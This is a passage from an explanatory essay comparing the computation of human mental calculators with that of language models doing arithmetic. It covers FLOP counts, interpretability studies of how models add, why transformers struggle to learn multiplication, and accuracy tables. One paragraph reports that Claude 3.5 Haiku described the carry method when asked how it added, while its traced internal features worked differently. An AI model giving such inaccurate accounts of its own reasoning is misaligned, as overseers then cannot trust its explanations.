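Experts improve even more in accuracy. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, ordinary adults got about 5% of their steps wrong. Shukla's World Cup result, 28 correct answers and three wrong ones, implies an error in about 0.05% of steps, a hundred times fewer. If an untrained adult gets 368 × 457 right in 27% of attempts, they need about two and a half minutes per correct answer. At the record rate, an expert would need about two seconds, which is faster by a factor of nearly 80, or 1.9 orders of magnitude.

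The benefit of practice looks larger on longer problems. An untrained adult who had a 5% chance of error at each step and didn't check the work would get an eight-digit product right about once in 28,000 attempts. At more than five minutes per attempt, each correct answer would take over 100 days of continuous work, compared with 21 seconds for the World Cup winner. The winner is therefore more than 400,000 times faster, or nearly six orders of magnitude, but nearly all of that difference comes from avoiding mistakes. In steps per second, the best human calculators are still about 14 orders of magnitude below the capacity attributed to their brains.

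## Language models: another system that spends vast computation on simple sums

Nobody can count the operations in a champion mental calculator's brain, but engineers can count those in a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models also use an enormous number of operations to work out a simple product, though the chips they run on can compute it in one operation.

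### What one product costs

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or numbers. As Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) note in *Close enough?*, the Llama 3 models treat a whole number of up to three digits as one token, while Qwen models use a token for each digit. To process a token, the model combines numbers that represent the text so far with its parameters, the billions of numbers that were adjusted in training. Each parameter contributes about one multiplication and one addition per token, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), so the cost is roughly:

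**FLOPs = 2 × active parameters × tokens**

The rule counts only active parameters because many large models use just some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-235B, for example, has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion for each token. The rule also leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another, but there are few of these in a short text.

Suppose a model has 10^11 active parameters, which *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) calls an overestimate for the freely downloadable models of early 2026. Each token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOPs. To multiply 368 by 457, the model might write that 368 × 400 = 147,200, 368 × 50 = 18,400 and 368 × 7 = 2,576, then add the three results. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that models favour splitting a number this way. With a few words of explanation, the working takes about 100 tokens,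 or 2 × 10^13 FLOPs. With the same FLOPs, the chips could have done 2 × 10^13 such multiplications directly.

A model that gives only the answer uses less computation. With one token per digit, it has to process 13 tokens, which are the eight in "368 × 457 =" and the first five digits of the answer.

| System | Operations used on 368 × 457 |
|---|---|
| Chip multiplying directly | 1 |
| Model with 2 billion parameters, answer only | 5 × 10^10 |
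| Model with 10^11 active parameters, answer only | 3 × 10^12 |
| The same model with 100 tokens of working | 2 × 10^13 |
| Brain credited with 10^15 operations per second, 40 seconds | 4 × 10^16 |

If the model's written working is equivalent to the 25 arithmetic steps in the school method, the model uses 8 × 10^11 FLOPs per step. The brain is credited with 2,000 times as many. The two are closer in energy use. At the V100 chip's best rate of 3 picojoules per FLOP, the model uses 60 joules, compared with 800 for the whole brain and about 40 for the brain's increase above its resting level.

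The model uses so much computation because it does nearly the same amount for every token, however easy. It uses 2 × 10^11 FLOPs whether it is writing a difficult digit or the word "the". The brain's energy use is similarly steady, rising only about 5% when a person starts to think hard.

### How models add

Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and the rest of the layer processes each token separately. The model develops its own methods for arithmetic during training instead of being programmed with them, so researchers have to work out afterwards what those methods are.

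*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It follows how features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable, affect one another. The model uses two paths at once. One estimates the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other finds that the last digit is 5, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together the paths give 95.

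When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, but the features they had traced did not work that way. The model had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, separately from learning to add.

The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in text that contains no obvious sum. In citations of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year of volume 36. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. Before it can add, the model has to determine from the context that addition is needed and which numbers to add, whereas with a pocket calculator the user does this.

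Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), examined three medium-sized models and found that they represent numbers along a helix, like a spiral staircase with one number on each step. A step's height gives the number's rough size. If the staircase makes a full turn every ten steps, the direction a step faces gives the last digit, so 6, 16 and 26 all face the same way. To add two numbers, the models combine their angles, much as we find the time nine hours after six o'clock. On a ten-hour dial, nine hours after 6 is 5, the last digit of 15. Changing the helix inside a model changed its answers to addition and subtraction problems, and the helix also plays some part in multiplication.

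Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a similar method that uses several circles in parallel. For 6 + 8, one circle gives the sum's remainder after dividing by 2, which is 0, and another gives its remainder after dividing by 5, which is 4. The only digit with both remainders is 4, the last digit of 14.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use angles because angles are more accurate. A model could add the sizes of the numbers directly, but its representation of size is noisy, and preliminary results indicated that one older model, GPT-J, would make many more mistakes that way. They compare this to people using decimal digits instead of slide rules. Von Neumann's argument about the precision of nerve signals also implies that a system with imprecise parts needs something like digits to calculate exactly.

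Turning a few dials and looking up a sum of two digits takes perhaps a few thousand operations, while the model performs 2 × 10^11 for each token.

### Why multiplication is hard to learn

In 2023 even GPT-4 struggled to multiply four-digit numbers without a calculator. Bai, Pres and colleagues investigated why in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025). They trained small transformers from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. Models that saw only problems and answers got about 81% of the digits right but less than 1% of the full products. A model with 12 layers did no better than one with two. Both models quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest, but never learned the four in the middle, which depend on the most digit products and carries.

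The two-layer model succeeded when the researchers trained it differently. At first, the training examples included written working. The researchers then removed a little of it at each stage until only the problem and answer were left. After 13 passes through the data, the model got all 1,000 test problems right without writing any working.

Bai and colleagues then looked inside the trained model. Attention heads in the first layer each pick out a pair of digits to multiply, and the model stores the results at earlier positions in the text. The second layer collects the results for the column it is working on. The researchers could read the column's total, including the carry, from the model's internal activity. World Cup competitors who use the criss-cross method keep track of the same total. When the researchers trained another two-layer model to predict these totals as well as the answer,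 it got 99% of products right without training on written working.

The same small network can therefore multiply correctly almost always or almost never, depending on how it learns. Threshold circuits showed that a few layers of simple parts are enough to multiply in principle, and this experiment shows that a network can learn such a method from examples if the training guides it. The brain may likewise have enough neurons to multiply quickly but no way to learn how to connect them.

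*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes part of the explanation. Bai and colleagues traced the problem to models' difficulty in learning to combine digits that are far apart in the text, but the later paper argues that this distance arises only because models receive the digits in a single line. If the digit products are laid out in a grid, each step of the calculation needs only neighbouring entries, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. For each token, a model with 10^11 active parameters does enough computation to use each of those 321 parameters about 300 million times.

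Another difficulty is that a language model normally has to write the leading digits first, while people usually work from the units upward because carries move to the left. If the model's tokens hold three digits each, it must write 168 before 176, so it has to do most of the multiplication before it writes anything. Videla's *Rune article companion* describes a similar problem in counting. The number after 314,582,706,999,999 is 314,582,707,000,000, so the model has to change 706 to 707 before it reaches the digits that cause the carry. Accuracy on problems like this was 18.75% at best, and the most common mistake was to repeat the previous number. Bai and colleagues avoided the difficulty by writing all their numbers backwards.

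Writing out the steps helps a language model because it allows a longer calculation. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, 94 in Qwen3-235B, but the tokens already written are input for the next one, so the calculation can continue from them. A hundred tokens amount to 9,400 layers in a row, close to the 8,000 successive neural steps a person has time for in 40 seconds.

A model may also be able to multiply and still give wrong answers. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained models on examples of which only some, in one case 10%, included the working. These models got almost every product wrong when they always chose the most likely next token, but some got about 10% right when they chose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. This suggests that they could multiply whenever they happened to write out the working.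 Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, then raised accuracy from nearly zero to 100%.

### How well current models multiply

The best models can now multiply four-digit numbers without writing out any steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models 1,000 such problems, with ten solved examples to show the format.

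| Model | Correct four-digit products, no working |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% |

Baherwani and colleagues warn against reading their results as a ranking, because they could not control how each company ran its model. But the top scores show that the failures of Bai and colleagues' small models do not reflect a limit on transformers in general.

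Models do better still when they can write out the working. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test, the GitHub user sanand0 (2025) asked models to solve seven problems five times each. The hardest was 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. No model had solved the hardest problem in May 2025, but the comparison is unreliable because a rounding error had made the earlier test's answer to that problem wrong.

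Small models still make many mistakes, and the mistakes fit the evidence about how models represent numbers. Bolton and colleagues gave five small models nearly 17,000 products to solve without writing out any steps. Qwen3.5-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, got only 26.5% of three-digit products right. Yet across all the problems, its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 93% of the time, compared with 44% by chance. It had evidently worked out the rough size of the answer, and whether the tens digit was odd or even, more reliably than the digit itself. The Llama and Gemma models in the test did not show this odd-even pattern, so other models may make mistakes for different reasons.

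More computation did not guarantee better arithmetic. Qwen3.5-0.8B uses less than half as many FLOPs per token as Qwen3.5-2B, but it got 60.8% of the products right, compared with 56.4% for the larger model.

### Judging a computer by its multiplication

Suppose someone can see the text that a computer produces but knows nothing about its hardware. The computer runs the model with 10^11 active parameters at 10^14 FLOP/s, so it writes 100 tokens of working for 368 × 457 in 0.2 seconds. The observer counts 25 arithmetic steps, or 125 per second, and decides that a claim of 10^14 operations per second must be wildly exaggerated. But the claim is correct. In the relation between speed, capacity and cost, everything is now known:

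**125 steps per second = 10^14 FLOP/s × 1 ÷ 8 × 10^11 FLOPs per step**

The observer makes the same inference as someone who concludes from slow mental arithmetic that estimates of the brain's computing power must be too high. The inference is invalid because it gives the wrong result for a computer whose capacity we know. A system can really have a large computing capacity, and use all of it, yet do far less arithmetic than that capacity would suggest.

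Computer chips often run below full capacity because they have to wait for data from memory. Companies reduce this waste by processing many users' requests together, which lets each chip do more useful work per second but doesn't reduce the number of FLOPs a model uses to multiply two numbers.

Most of the model's FLOPs probably do nothing for the multiplication and should not count towards it. But the same parameters, using the same number of FLOPs per token, also let the model translate, write software and explain a joke. Counting only the operations that helped with 368 × 457 would suggest that the computer has almost no capacity, although it needs much of that capacity for other tasks.

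A better objection is that the brain's gap is much larger. Language models show that a useful system can use 8 × 10^11 operations on an arithmetic step, but the brain is credited with 1.6 × 10^15. Models could come much closer to the brain's total. One with 10^12 active parameters that wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning would use 2 × 10^16 FLOPs, half as many as the brain is supposed to use in 40 seconds. Few models would need to write that much to work out a three-digit product, but their design would allow it.

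The example of language models does not show that the brain performs 10^15 operations per second. A brain that performed only 10^10 useful operations per second would multiply at the same speed if it used proportionally fewer on each step. Language models make either figure believable, because they show that a system trained for general use can waste nearly all the computation it uses for arithmetic.

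Language models may give some support to lower estimates of the brain's computing capacity. A model with 10^11 active parameters that wrote four tokens per second, about as fast as people talk, would need only 8 × 10^11 FLOP/s, about a thousandth of the capacity credited to the brain. This comparison doesn't give an estimate for the whole brain, because the model doesn't have to see, balance or control a body, and what it writes may be worse than what a person would say. But it is better evidence of how much computation a brain needs than the speed at which either system multiplies.

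### How far the comparison with the brain goes

A language model runs on chips with circuits that multiply numbers, and it uses them constantly. To find one product with 100 tokens of working, it performs about 10^13 multiplications. Yet it has no direct way to send 368 and 457 to one of those circuits, because its program fixes which numbers they multiply. So even a machine made largely of multipliers can be bad at multiplication. The comparison with the brain is limited, though, because nobody knows whether neurons could do anything like 10^15 multiplications per second under any program.

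Models can avoid the problem by using a calculator or running code. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested several leading models of 2024 and 2025 on adding numbers of up to 100 digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution. But the model still has to write the request. If that takes 20 tokens, a model with 10^11 active parameters uses 4 × 10^12 FLOPs to request a multiplication that takes one FLOP. Similarly, if the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, it performs 5 × 10^15 in the five seconds it takes a person to type the problem into a pocket calculator.

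Models also learn differently from people. They train on far more text than anyone could read, including many worked calculations, and they receive digits as tokens, so they don't have to recognise them by sight. We might therefore expect them to waste less computation on arithmetic than people do. Models break a multiplication into the same steps as people because they learned those steps from text written mostly by people, so we can learn little about the brain from this resemblance.

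Researchers can examine a model much more thoroughly than a brain, because they can record every number inside it, change any of them and run the same problem again. Even so, they have explained only parts of how models do arithmetic. They know how many FLOPs a model uses in total, but not how many of those the answer needs.
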